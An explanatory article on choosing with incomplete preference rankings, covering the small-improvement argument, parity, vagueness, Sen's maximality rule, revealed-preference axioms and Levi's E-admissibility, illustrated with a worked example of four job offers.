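# Choosing when options cannot be fully ranked: maximality, satisficing and intransitive preferences

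## What an incomplete ranking is

Decision theory studies how a person should choose, given what she wants and believes. Most of it assumes that, for any two options, she either prefers one or finds them equally good. Her ranking is incomplete when this assumption fails for at least one pair. For example, someone offered one job abroad and another near her ageing parents may think about both for weeks, prefer neither, and still deny that they are equally good. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether a rational person can have an incomplete ranking. They have also developed several rules for choosing with one, because the usual rule, to take an option at least as good as all the others, may pick out no option.

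In *Value Incommensurability*, a 2022 collection of essays, Andersson and Herlitz trace the word "incommensurable" to the Pythagoreans, who found that the ratio of a square's side to its diagonal cannot be written in whole numbers. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz has had the most influence on the modern debate about incommensurable values. In 1986 he proposed a test for when two valuable options cannot be compared.

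### Preferences, ties and gaps

Strict preference and indifference can both be defined in terms of weak preference. A person weakly prefers X to Y when she ranks X above Y or level with it. Someone who would be at least as happy with Assam as with Darjeeling weakly prefers Assam to Darjeeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the standard definitions of the other two relations. She strictly prefers X to Y when she weakly prefers X to Y but does not weakly prefer Y to X, as when she would take tea over coffee and not the reverse. She is indifferent when she weakly prefers each to the other, as with two cups from the same pot.

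In the fourth case, neither option is at least as preferred as the other. Such a pair is a gap. The encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Other authors call this a preferential gap, incomparability or incommensurability, but the philosopher Ruth Chang uses "incommensurability" only for options that share no unit of measurement. Chang (2017) points out in *Hard Choices* that such options may still be easy to rank. No unit measures what a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each add to a life, but the achievement clearly adds more.

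A ranking is complete if it compares every pair of options. A person's ranking can be incomplete without her noticing. If she prefers one of five objects to all the others, she can choose it without comparing the remaining four with each other.

Transitivity says that if X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as preferred as Z. Someone who likes Lisbon at least as much as Rome, and Rome at least as much as Oslo, must like Lisbon at least as much as Oslo. Transitivity also implies that if she strictly prefers Lisbon to Rome and is indifferent between Rome and Oslo, she strictly prefers Lisbon to Oslo. But if there is a gap between Lisbon and Rome and another between Rome and Oslo, transitivity implies nothing about Lisbon and Oslo.

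Acyclicity is weaker than transitivity. It rules out only chains of strict preference that return to their starting point, such as preferring apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples. A person's ranking may be acyclic but not transitive if, for example, she is indifferent between cups of coffee that differ by one grain of sugar, which she cannot taste, but not between cups that differ by a thousand grains, which she can.

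Many of the arguments rely on small changes to an option, so two more terms are useful. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses "souring" for an option that is just like the original except that it is certainly worse in some respect the person cares about. A sweetening is just like the original except that it is certainly better in some such respect. For example, the same flat at a slightly lower rent is a sweetening.

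### The small-improvement argument

Raz's example is a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. She prefers neither. Are the two careers tied? To find out, make the law career a little better, say by adding some money to the salary, and ask again. Three facts about her are then on the table:

1. She strictly prefers neither the law career nor the music career.
2. She strictly prefers the law career with the extra money to the law career without it.
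3. She does not strictly prefer the law career with the extra money to the music career.

Suppose the original careers were tied. She prefers the better-paid law career to the ordinary one, and the ordinary one is level with music, so she must prefer the better-paid law career to music. That contradicts the third fact. So the careers are not tied, and since she prefers neither, they form a gap. The argument uses transitivity only once, to infer that a career better than one level with music is also better than music. Chang defends this step as a principle of substitution, on which either of two equally good things can replace the other in any comparison.

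The argument is older than Raz. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the statistician Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and the psychologist Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Chang gave it its present name. In her example, a diner finds neither lemon sorbet nor apple pie tastier than the other. The diner then adds whipped cream to the pie and finds it better than before, but still not tastier than the sorbet.

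The argument depends on there being improvements that are large enough for the person to plainly notice but too small to decide the choice. If the improvement is too slight, the diner may not notice it and the second fact no longer holds, so Chang suggests adding another dollop and some cinnamon. If it is too large, it decides the choice and the third fact no longer holds. For example, a salary ten times higher would decide the choice for most people who hesitate between law and music. Improvements of the right size seem very likely to exist for careers, but not for two brands of the same washing powder.

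*Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens 2024) works out exactly how much the argument establishes. It first shows that the improvement is one of three small changes that would make the argument work. One can also make the law career slightly worse and find that the person still does not prefer music to it. Or one can replace an option with a variant she likes exactly as much, and find that the variant compares differently with the other option. In the paper's example of this last change, a listener has no preference between a 1966 Bayreuth *Tristan* and the first of two Bob Dylan concerts in Amsterdam in 2009. She is indifferent between the two concerts, yet prefers the second one to the opera because of a song that Dylan sang only that night.

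Each version rules out a tie if and only if the person's ranking of the three options satisfies a particular part of transitivity. The improvement version requires that someone who prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z prefers X to Z. The souring version requires that someone who is indifferent between X and Y and prefers Y to Z prefers X to Z. The neutral version requires indifference itself to be transitive. Full transitivity implies all three conditions.

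So a person with the three attitudes cannot have a ranking that is both complete and transitive, but she could have one that is complete and acyclic. Suppose she is indifferent between music and either law career, but prefers the better-paid law career to the ordinary one. She has ranked every pair, and her strict preferences do not form a cycle. An observer who knew only the three attitudes could not tell her from someone whose ranking has a gap, so van Hees and his co-authors deny that the argument proves incompleteness by itself. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, a journal article, raises a related objection that the argument is no use to anyone without a prior reason to keep transitivity rather than completeness. If we assume completeness instead, the same three attitudes count against transitivity.

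A weaker premise still yields a gap. Suzumura consistency, which van Hees and colleagues take from the economist Kotaro Suzumura, forbids any chain of weak preferences from X to Y when the person strictly prefers Y to X. If the person with the two careers satisfies it, there must be a gap somewhere among her three options, and for most purposes its location hardly matters. Either the gap is between the original two careers, as in the original argument, or she is indifferent between those and the gap is between music and the better-paid law career.

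They suggest that a complete ranking, rather than an incomplete one as is usually feared, may cause trouble for rational choice. If her ranking is incomplete, it may be Suzumura-consistent, meaning it contains no cycle with a strict preference in it. If it is complete, it does contain such a cycle, because she ranks better-paid law above ordinary law, ordinary law equally with music, and music equally with better-paid law.

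For careers, the alternative of a complete but intransitive ranking is hard to believe. Intransitive indifference makes sense where differences are too small to detect, as with the grains of sugar, but the lawyer notices the extra salary and wants it. If she were indifferent between the original careers, it is hard to see why the extra money would not give her a preference.

### How a range of weights produces gaps

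Gaps in a ranking commonly arise when a person cares about two goods but knows only roughly how much each should count. She rejects some numerical weightings as absurd and accepts a range of others as reasonable. Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, describes a proposal of this form by the economist Amartya Sen, who was concerned with weighing one person's good against another's. Each accepted weighting ranks all the options completely, but one option is "clearly above" another only if it is above it on every weighting in the range. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, states the same idea for preferences, with a set of admissible complete rankings that together yield one incomplete preference.

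Take a person with four job offers, each scored on achievement and on time with family and friends. The scores are points with no fixed upper limit. Job A scores 12 on achievement and 2 on time. Job A-minus is a souring of A, with 11 on achievement and the same 2 on time. Job B reverses A, with 2 on achievement and 12 on time, and job C scores 6 on both. She thinks the weight on achievement may reasonably be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and the rest of the weight goes to time. These are her admissible weights. If *w* is the weight on achievement, the value of a job is

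*w* × achievement + (1 − *w*) × time.

At a weight of 0.3, for instance, A is worth 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 2 = 5.

| Job | Achievement | Time | Value at *w* = 0.3 | Value at *w* = 0.5 | Value at *w* = 0.7 | Range of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 to 9 |
| A-minus | 11 | 2 | 4.7 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 4.7 to 8.3 |
| B | 2 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 5 to 9 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | always 6 |

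She strictly prefers one job to another when it scores higher under every admissible weight, and she is indifferent when the two score the same under every one. Otherwise, there is a gap in her ranking.

A and A-minus differ only by a point of achievement, so A is ahead by exactly *w*, which is never less than 0.3. She therefore strictly prefers A to A-minus. Their ranges in the last column overlap for most of their length, but this doesn't affect the preference, because whatever weight applies to A also applies to A-minus.

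Each of the other five comparisons changes direction somewhere inside her range, so those five pairs are gaps in her ranking. A beats B when the weight on achievement is above 0.5 and loses when it is below. A beats C only above 0.4, and B beats C only below 0.6. A-minus beats B only above about 0.53 and C only above about 0.44.

The table illustrates the small-improvement argument. A-minus and B form a gap. A is clearly better than A-minus, but it also forms a gap with B. For a person who accepts only the weight 0.5, however, A and B are tied at 7, and taking a single point from A is enough to make her prefer B. In both a gap and a tie, the person prefers neither option. But recording a gap as a tie is a mistake, because a small change that would break a tie can leave a gap in place.

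A large enough change closes the gap. Suppose B is fixed and A's score on achievement varies. Below about 6.3, B wins under every admissible weight, and above about 25.3, A does. Between those scores, the two form a gap. Broome builds his analysis on the same kind of case. He compares an adventurous career with a secure one and imagines the secure one's income rising from very poor to very high. The secure career begins clearly worse and ends clearly better, and in between the comparison has no definite answer.

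The number of unranked pairs depends on which weights the person can rule out. If she came to think that achievement deserved a weight of at least 0.55, she could rank four of the five unranked pairs, leaving only B and C.

Preferences of this kind are always transitive. If one job scores higher than a second under every weight, and the second scores higher than a third, then the first scores higher than the third under every weight. So a person whose gaps come from weights cannot avoid the conclusion of the small-improvement argument by giving up transitivity. But Bradley lists other sources of gaps, including limited access to one's own preferences and bets on events whose probability the person can state only imprecisely.

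### What a gap might be

A gap in a person's ranking can be interpreted in four main ways, which differ on whether the person has missed some fact about the two options.

On the most deflationary reading, she has a complete ranking but does not know it. One career is better for her, or they are exactly level, and with enough information or reflection she would find out which. Some gaps are surely like this. In *Optimization and Maximization*, a set of lecture slides on Sen's work, Gray distinguishes "tentative" incompleteness, where a person has not finished comparing, from "assertive" incompleteness, where she denies that the options compare. Chang answers the ignorance reading with the dessert example. You are the authority on which of two things tastes better to you now, so if you have tasted both and find neither tastier, there is nothing more to discover. This reply is strong for desserts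 but weaker for careers, where much of the difficulty is ignorance about how each would turn out. Chang claims only that some choices are hard for reasons other than lack of information.

Raz held that when options cannot be ranked, they are incomparable, meaning that it is false that either is better, false that they are equal, and no other comparison holds between them. Chang objects that this leaves it unclear how people decide. When one option is better, it is rational to choose it, and when two are equal, it is rational to pick either. If nothing at all relates them, she argues, a person can only "plump", which is not an exercise of reason. Yet people seem to choose careers and places to live for reasons. Broome also disagrees with Raz, but he does not accept Chang's argument, and denies that rational choice requires a belief that one option is better.

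Chang's own proposal is parity, a fourth way for two options to compare alongside better, worse and equal. She says a difference in value can have a size and a direction. If one option is better, the difference has both; if the options are equal, it has neither; and if they are on a par, it has a size but no direction. To support this, Chang (2002) compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo in *The Possibility of Parity*. She imagines a sequence of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, that begins with Michelangelo and ends with someone who is plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. She holds that one small step along a single dimension cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart is also comparable with every earlier sculptor in the sequence, including Michelangelo.

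Chang sees that this resembles the old paradox in which removing one grain at a time never stops a heap from being a heap, and she argues at length that the resemblance is harmless. In the example of the four jobs, the person strictly prefers B when A's achievement score is 6, but has a gap when it is 7. A small step does open a gap in this model, so the chain works only if we already think the gap is something other than incomparability.

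Broome interprets gaps in a ranking as vagueness. "Better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does. Each admissible weight is one way of making the phrase precise, and under each of them A is better than B, worse, or equal. It is then true that one of these three relations holds, but not true of any particular one. His main argument relies on what he calls the collapsing principle, by which X is better than Y if it is false that Y is better than X and not false that X is better than Y. If you had to award a prize to one of them, you would give it to X without hesitation. If the principle holds, a zone of true incomparability could not have blurred edges, because at a blurred edge it would be false that one option is better and not false that the other is. Sharp edges seem unbelievable for a word like "better", so Broome concludes that there is no such zone.

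Broome no longer treats the principle as a proof, only as evidence that holds for ordinary cases. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, he accepts a counterexample from the philosopher Luke Elson. Elson imagines preferring any large country to any that is not large for a holiday, with no other preference about size. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. The principle makes France definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. It also makes China definitely better than France, which requires France to be definitely not large.

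What a person ought to do can depend on which reading is right. If she is merely ignorant, she may choose wrongly, and it can be worth gathering more information first. If the options are incomparable, more information may not help. If they are on a par, Chang thinks she can create a new reason to choose one by committing herself to it. Broome's vagueness reading has its most surprising consequence when she makes more than one choice. Suppose she turns down A in favour of B, and later turns down B in favour of A-minus. She ends up with a job worse than A, which she refused. On the incomparability reading she may have done nothing wrong at either step, since she never gave up a job for a worse one. On Broome's reading she definitely made a mistake, though it may be impossible to say at which step. She was wrong to turn down A if the weight is above 0.5, and wrong to give up B if it is 0.5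 or less.

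## Maximality: choosing any option that nothing beats

The person with the four job offers strictly prefers A to A-minus, and every other pair is a gap, but she still has to take one of the jobs. A rule to take the best one does not help her, because none is at least as preferred as each of the other three. Amartya Sen defends a weaker rule, called maximality, which allows a person to take any option as long as they do not strictly prefer another available option to it.

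### Optimal and maximal options

Write x ≽ y when a person weakly prefers x to y, and x ≻ y when she strictly prefers x to y. Let S be the set of options she can choose from. The optimal options in S are

Opt(S) = {x in S : x ≽ y for every y in S}.

The maximal options are

M(S) = {x in S : there is no y in S with y ≻ x}.

An optimal option is at least as good as every alternative, while an option is maximal if no alternative is better. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, finds the distinction in a 1939 book by Bourbaki, the collective pen name of a group of French mathematicians, and complains that writers on ethics often overlook it.

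The four jobs give different answers depending on which of them are on offer:

| Jobs on offer | Optimal | Maximal |
|---|---|---|
| A, A-minus | A | A |
| A-minus, B | none | A-minus, B |
| A, A-minus, B | none | A, B |
| A, A-minus, B, C | none | A, B, C |

With all four on offer, A-minus loses to A. Nothing beats A, B or C, so she may take any of those three.

Every optimal option is maximal, because someone who weakly prefers x to y cannot strictly prefer y to x. A maximal option can fail to be optimal only if her ranking is incomplete. If her ranking is complete and she doesn't strictly prefer y to x, she must strictly prefer x to y or be indifferent, and either way she weakly prefers x to y.

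If her ranking is transitive, she can adopt maximality without changing any choice that the usual rule already settles, because the two rules differ only where no option is optimal. Suppose z is optimal and x is maximal. Then z ≽ x, and since z does not beat x, x ≽ z. By transitivity, x is then at least as preferred as everything else in S, so x is also optimal.

An option can be optimal even if the ranking is incomplete. If the weight on achievement were at least 0.55, A would be optimal even though B and C are not ranked against each other.

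### Choosing before the ranking is finished

Sen's best-known illustration is Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two haystacks because it cannot decide which to eat. In a 1997 article, quoted at length in *Optimization and Beyond* (2024), Sen assumes that the donkey cannot rank the haystacks. In the usual telling it is indifferent between them, but then both would be optimal and it could eat either. If it cannot rank them, neither is optimal, and Sen's slogan is that "only an ass will wait for optimization". Both haystacks are still maximal. Starving is not, because the donkey prefers either haystack to that.

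People sometimes behave like the donkey. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues, 2022) repeats a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who found two attractive encyclopedias so hard to choose between that he bought neither. If the shop had stocked only one, he would happily have bought it. If he preferred each encyclopedia to none, buying neither was the only choice that maximality ruled out.

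Sen's argument covers both the tentative and the assertive gaps distinguished in section 1. A person with a tentative gap might close it with more information or thought, but she may have to choose before then. Sen thinks that advising her to find out more evades the question of what she should do now. His answer is to choose an option that she can't identify as worse than another.

Sen illustrates assertive gaps with Ashraf, an opponent of terrorism in West Asia who can prevent only one of two attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. After reasoning as far as possible, Ashraf may conclude that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. Sen denies that this is laziness or a failure of reason, since Ashraf has answered every question about how the two compare. Anyone who insists that one outcome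 must be at least as good as the other has to give a reason. Saying that this would make decisions easier begs the question, because maximality already allows a reasoned decision. Ashraf can still rule out anything worse than both attacks, such as the destruction of all Iraq.

*Optimization and Beyond* rejects the donkey example. It asks why the threat of starvation is not itself a reason to rank the haystacks as equals. If it is such a reason, the donkey has two optimal options and doesn't need Sen's rule. But the threat shows only that each haystack is better than starving, not how the haystacks compare with each other. If adding a carrot to one haystack would not make it better than the other, the two are not equals.

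The article also argues that where more inquiry could close a gap, we should inquire instead of picking. Its example is a doctor early in the COVID-19 pandemic who is considering a drug cocktail that includes chloroquine. Trials have not shown that it works, some patients have had dangerous heart-rhythm problems, and the doctor can't rank prescribing it against not prescribing it. This is a good reason to run trials, but the doctor must decide whether to give the cocktail to the current patient before they finish. So the advice to inquire adds to Sen's rule but doesn't replace it.

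### Why a finite set always has a maximal option

A rule that sometimes permitted nothing would not help the donkey. If S is finite and strict preference is acyclic, there is always a maximal option:

1. Start with any option in S and call it x₁. If nothing in S beats it, it is maximal and the search is over.
2. If something does beat it, move to one such option and call it x₂. Ask the same question of x₂, and continue in this way.
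3. Suppose the search never ended. Since S is finite, it would sooner or later return to an option it had already visited.
4. Each option in the search beats the one before it, so a return would be a chain of strict preferences leading back to its starting point. Acyclicity rules this out.
5. So the search ends, and it can end only at an option that nothing beats.

Starting from A-minus, for example, she moves to A and stops.

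If either condition fails, the maximal set can be empty. When S is infinite, there may always be a better option, as when someone may name any whole number and receive that many pounds. When her strict preferences form a cycle and S contains only the options in that cycle, for each option there is another she prefers. Someone whose gaps come from a range of weights cannot have such cycles, because her preferences are transitive.

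Transitivity also guarantees that every rejected option loses to one she may choose, not merely to another rejected option. If the search starts from a rejected option, each option along the way beats the one before it, so the last beats the first. Adding a new option that loses to one already on offer can't change the maximal set either, since anything the new option beats already lost to the existing option.

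In experiments on the "attraction effect", however, an option often becomes more popular when a slightly inferior version of it joins the set. Lombardi (2007), in *Essays on behavioural economic theory*, models this with a person who first finds the maximal options and then drops any for which another maximal option beats everything it beats and more. Offered all four jobs, this person would take A, because A beats A-minus while B and C beat nothing. Under maximality, adding A-minus does not make A more likely to be chosen.

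### Consistency from one set to another

Economists test a choice rule by comparing what it allows from different sets of options. Three properties are standard.

Contraction, which Sen called property α, requires that if an option is a permissible choice from a set, it is also a permissible choice from any subset that contains it. Sen's example is that if the world champion of some game is a Pakistani, that player must also be the champion of Pakistan. Maximality satisfies contraction, because if nothing in a set beats an option, nothing in a subset does either.

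Expansion, or property γ, requires that an option she could choose from each of two sets is also one she could choose from the two combined. *Optimization and Beyond* gives the example of a university teacher who is among the best at classical logic and also at non-classical logic, and must therefore be among the best logic teachers. Maximality satisfies this too, because anything that beat the option in the combined set would also have beaten it in one of the original two.

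Maximality violates property β. This property requires that if she would choose either of two options from a small set, then from any larger set containing it she must be willing to choose both or neither. In sporting terms, if two players share the championship of Pakistan, either both are world champions or neither is. The second and third rows of the table show the violation. When only A-minus and B are on offer, she may choose either, but when A is added, she may still choose B but not A-minus.

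Property β is reasonable if she finds A-minus and B equally good, since anything that beats one should beat the other. It is unreasonable if there is a gap between them. A beats A-minus because it is the same job with an extra point of achievement, and that extra point gives her no reason to reject B.

The failure matters because most economic theory assumes the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP). Suppose x and y are both available in two sets, and a person would choose x from the first and y from the second. WARP requires that she also be willing to choose x from the second. *A Model of Choice with Minimal Compromise* (2020) cites a proof that WARP is equivalent to α and β together. A person who follows maximality and has a gap in her ranking can therefore violate WARP, and an economist who uses WARP as a test of rationality would count her as irrational.

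Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, propose a weaker test. In their example, which Alcantud and colleagues retell, Mrs Watson is renting a film for her children. Alice ranks the films Y, Z, X, and Tom ranks them X, Y, Z. Mrs Watson strictly prefers one film to another only if both children do, so she prefers Y to Z and has no other preference. She flips a coin to choose between X and Z, and when all three films are available, she flips a coin between X and Y. Under WARP, Z should remain a possible choice, because she was willing to choose it when X was the alternative and she is still willing to choose X. But it is sensible for her to exclude Z, since both children prefer Y.

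Their replacement is the weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority, or WARNI. Suppose that x is in a set S and that, for each option y the person would choose from S, there is some set containing both x and y from which she would choose x. WARNI then requires that she also be willing to choose x from S. The idea is that she has no ground for rejecting x if she has shown that none of the options she would choose from S beats it.

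For finite sets and transitive strict preferences, maximality satisfies WARNI. If she rejects an option from S, she strictly prefers some maximal option z in S to it. She would never choose the rejected option from any set containing z, so WARNI does not require her to accept it from S.

If we can observe what she would choose from every pair, the axiom also implies that she would choose exactly the maximal options. Count x as strictly preferred to y, so that x beats y, when she would choose only x from the two. Suppose she would choose x from a larger set S. For any y in S, WARNI then requires her to be willing to choose x from the pair of x and y, because S also contains y. Hence nothing in S beats x. Conversely, suppose nothing in S beats x. Then for each y that she would choose from S, she would also choose x from the pair of x and y, so WARNI requires her to be willing to choose x from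 S.

Eliaz and Ok's result challenges the common belief in economics that the preferences a person reveals by choosing must be complete. The small-improvement argument also applies to choices. If she would choose either A-minus or B, and A beats A-minus but not B, an observer can infer that she has no ranking of A-minus and B. Without a third option that compares differently with the two, the observer can't tell whether she is indifferent between them or unable to rank them.

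Applying the test is harder because WARNI concerns everything a person would be willing to choose from a set, while a shopper normally picks only one thing. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), which studies the problem experimentally, calls separating strict preference, indifference and indecisiveness "a challenging task".

Maximality also allows some choices that WARNI rules out. Suppose someone prefers apples to pears and pears to plums, but cannot rank apples against plums. Her preferences are acyclic but not transitive. From all three fruits, maximality allows her to choose only apples, since pears lose to apples and plums lose to pears. But from apples and plums alone she may choose plums, and WARNI then requires that she also be allowed to choose plums from all three, so she violates WARNI by following maximality. This may matter for real choosers,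 since *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds incompleteness and intransitivity together in its data. It also notes that economists have no standard model of choice under risk that allows for both.

### Gaps recorded as ties

Sen also showed that a person who follows maximality chooses as if she were indifferent between any two options that her ranking leaves unranked. Suppose we replace each gap in her ranking with a tie. An option is optimal in the new ranking if and only if no rival beats it in the original, so the optimal options of the new ranking are the maximal options of the original.

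For a single decision, gaps make no practical difference, and she might as well call them ties. If she ranks A, B and C as tied for first and A-minus last, the best options are the same three jobs as before.

Suppose that A's employer improves the offer by a point of achievement, creating a new job, A-plus, with 13 on achievement and 2 on time, while the old offer remains open. The list places A-plus above A, and therefore above B and C, which were level with A. If she follows the list, she must take A-plus. But she still does not prefer A-plus to B or C, because at a weight of 0.3 on achievement it is worth 5.3, against 9 for B and 6 for C. Her maximal options are now A-plus, B and C.

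She could avoid the mistake by keeping the ties but not applying transitivity to them. She would then record that B ties with both A and A-plus, although A-plus beats A. Her choices would match maximality in every set, but these "ties" would be gaps in her ranking rather than judgements of equality.

### Whether the rule permits too much

Of the four jobs, maximality removes only A-minus, which she probably wouldn't have taken anyway. In other cases it removes nothing. Suppose there are eleven jobs that trade the two goods point for point, scoring 12 and 2, 11 and 3, and so on to 2 and 12. Jobs nearer the start of the list are better at any weight above 0.5 on the first good, and jobs nearer the end are better at any weight below it. Every pair is therefore a gap, and she may take any of the eleven.

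A ranks above C at weights of 0.5 or more, and B ranks above C at weights of 0.5 or less. C therefore never comes first, but maximality keeps it because neither A nor B ranks above it at every admissible weight. E-admissibility would remove C, since it keeps only options that are best under at least one admissible weight. Over repeated choices, steps that maximality permits individually can add up to a loss.

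*Optimization and Beyond* argues, more fundamentally, that maximality sometimes permits choices that are not justified. In *Sophie's Choice*, a guard in a Nazi camp tells a mother that one of her two children will live and that she must say which. Her options are unranked, so each is maximal, and the rule implies that she has a rationally justified choice. The article describes this as hard to believe. It calls a choice hard when no option is rationally justified, and argues that if any choice is hard, this one is.

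It then supports the example with a proof. The main premise is that adding an option cannot make an easy choice hard if choosing between the new option and each previously justified one is not hard. Suppose we also agree with Sen that a choice with a maximal option is never hard. Then choosing from a single option is not hard, and neither is choosing from a pair, since two options cannot beat each other. Adding options one at a time shows that no choice among finitely many options is hard. Anyone who accepts the premise and believes that hard choices exist must therefore reject Sen's rule.

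The proof adds less to the example than it seems to. When preferences are acyclic, every finite set has a maximal option, so Sen's rule implies without any further premise that there are no hard choices in this sense. The premise about adding options is needed only for cycles. That leaves the intuition about Sophie, which a defender of maximality can explain differently. If refusing to answer would mean that both children die, then naming either child is better than refusing, and she does nothing irrational by naming one. Her choice is still agonising and the loss just as great, so it is hard in the ordinary sense even though she is permitted to choose either way.

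Bellanca and Biggeri (2013) argue in *Capabilities and Human Dilemmas* that Sen accommodates incompleteness so comfortably that he loses sight of real dilemmas. In their version of the donkey story, an exhausted donkey stands at a crossroads with oats down one road and water down the other, and it will die without both. They also describe a mother who can pay for musical training for only one of two equally talented twins. She finds it wrong to toss a coin, because she wants a decision that she can give reasons for and recognise as her own. Maximality does not supply those reasons. The donkey's case seems less damaging to maximality, since if choosing the oats, choosing the water and staying put all end in the same death, no rule could have helped.

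Sen replies to the charge of permissiveness that the latitude comes from the person's values and that a rule should not hide it. Reasoning takes her to the maximal options, but which of them she chooses "cannot be guided by reasoning alone". A single answer would require a comparison that her partial ranking does not contain. Sen adds that people should still try to rank every pair they can.

A partial ranking can settle many questions. Bellanca and Biggeri quote an example of Sen's in which people disagree about whether one good should count for a half, a third, a quarter or a fifth as much as another. They can all agree that one unit of the first good and two of the second are better than two of the first and one of the second. If the first good counts for a half, the first bundle scores 2.5 against 2, and if it counts for a fifth, 2.2 against 1.4. Sen makes the same point about politics.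 Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft would have disagreed about the ideal society but could still agree firmly that slavery should end.

Narrowing the range of weights usually produces a complete ranking well before only one weight is left. In the job seeker's case, a range from 0.45 to 0.55 would be enough to remove C, and one from 0.61 to 0.7 would rank all four jobs, with A first and B last. If she cannot narrow her original range, then on Sen's view her values can only narrow the choice to the three remaining jobs.

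## Rules that narrow the maximal set

Maximality uses only the person's partial ranking, which does not rank A against C. The range of weights she derived it from also shows that A is ahead of C whenever achievement has a weight above 0.4, and by how much. Several rules use this information to choose among A, B and C.

### E-admissibility

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed E-admissibility in 1974. The E stands for "expectation", because his own examples mostly concern uncertain outcomes. If v(x, *w*) is the value of x at weight *w*, the E-admissible options are

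E(S) = {x in S : for some admissible *w*, v(x, *w*) ≥ v(y, *w*) for every y in S}.

Job A is worth 2 + 10*w* and job B is worth 12 − 10*w*, so the better of the two is worth at least 7 at any weight *w*. Job C is never best because it is always worth 6, and A-minus is never best because it is always worth less than A. Only A and B are E-admissible, since each is best at some weight.

C is still maximal because maximality requires only that an option be at least as good as each rival at some weight, which can differ from rival to rival. C is at least as good as A at weights up to 0.4, and at least as good as B at weights from 0.6 upwards. E-admissibility requires a single weight at which an option is at least as good as all its rivals, and C has no such weight. Because this requirement is stricter, every E-admissible option is maximal. The two rules agree when there are only two options, since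 each option then has only one rival.

If C scored 8 on both goods instead of 6, it would be the best job at weights between 0.4 and 0.6, so all three jobs would be E-admissible. Maximality permits all three jobs in both cases, and does so as long as C is worth between 5 and 9.

Levi's *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999) makes this insensitivity its main objection to maximality. Levi imagines someone who has no idea how probable a hypothesis is and may take one of two bets or neither. The first bet wins $55 if the hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. At any probability, one of the bets gains at least $5 on average, so declining both is never best. If each bet instead wins $45 or loses $55, declining both is best for probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55. E-admissibility forbids declining in the first version and allows it in the second,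 whereas maximality allows all three options in both.

Levi also explains where the information is lost. The maximal options are exactly those that come first in at least one complete ranking that agrees with the person's partial ranking. In the jobs example, one such ranking puts C first, although no admissible weight produces that ranking. By following maximality, she treats it as if it were one of her own views.

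E-admissibility does not always narrow the choice. The eleven jobs that trade the two goods point for point are all worth 7 at a weight of 0.5, so she may still take any of them. E-admissibility can also allow options that look foolish. Seamus Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* describes a coin of unknown bias and two bets. One pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. The other pays a tiny sum for certain, plus £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. The second bet is better only if the coin almost always lands heads or almost never does. Yet if she can't exclude those extremes, both bets are E-admissible.

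Similarly, a job with 0 on achievement and 13 on time would beat B only at weights below a third. It would be E-admissible because her range starts at 0.3, but not if the range started at 0.35. Few people could say with confidence whether the range should start at 0.3 or 0.35.

### Whether C is a reasonable compromise

Levi's positive argument for E-admissibility is an analogy with belief. We should not judge a proposition true if we have ruled it out, and he thinks we likewise should not choose an option if every valuation we accept ranks some other option above it.

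The strength of this argument depends on what a gap is. If one weight is correct and she doesn't know which, she can still be certain that C is not the best job. She can also be certain of this if "better" is vague, as on Broome's reading, because some other job is better than C however she makes the word precise. If A, B and C are truly incomparable, no weight is correct, and the range of weights only summarises the comparisons she is willing to make. The fact that C is not best at any weight is then weaker evidence against it.

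A defender of maximality can reply that someone who identifies with none of these views has no reason to follow any one of them, and may prefer a job that is tolerable on all of them.

She may value balance for its own sake, because she wants a life with some of each good. In that case, her scores don't include that value. If she deducts more than a point from each of A and B for being lopsided, C becomes the best job at a weight of 0.5, and E-admissibility allows her to choose it.

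Or she may like C because it is safe, since it is worth 6 whatever the weight. But it is not obvious what C protects her from, because a weight is not an event with an uncertain outcome. Safety makes more sense if she expects to settle on a weight later and judge her choice by it. Even then, if she thinks 0.3 and 0.7 are equally likely, A is worth 7 on average and C only 6. To choose C, she must care more about avoiding a low value than about getting a high one.

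A couple may have a better reason to compromise. If one partner's weight is 0.3 and the other's is 0.7, A is worth 5 to the first and 9 to the second, while C is worth 6 to each. They might choose C because it is fairer. Fairness concerns how to treat two people, and it is hard to see what similar reason one person weighing two goods would have.

Levi (2006) allows some compromises. In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, he imagines two leaders, George and Tony, deciding what to do about the Iraq war. George ranks staying the course first and leaving at once last, and Tony ranks them the other way round. Both put a phased withdrawal in between. Each man's best option scores 1 and his worst 0. If both score the phased withdrawal below 0.5, it is closer to each man's worst option than to his best, so Levi calls it "second worst" and forbids it. If both score it at 0.5 or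 more, he permits it.

For the person with the job offers, C is second worst. At a weight of 0.7, its value of 6 is a quarter of the way from B's 5 to A's 9, and at 0.3 it is a quarter of the way from A's 5 to B's 9. C would need a value of at least 7 to pass.

A compromise is best on some average of two people's views exactly when their scores for it add up to at least 1. Levi is slightly wrong to say that it fails only if both people score it below 0.5. If George scores the phased withdrawal at 0.8 and Tony scores it at 0.1, the total is 0.9, so it is not best on any average of their views.

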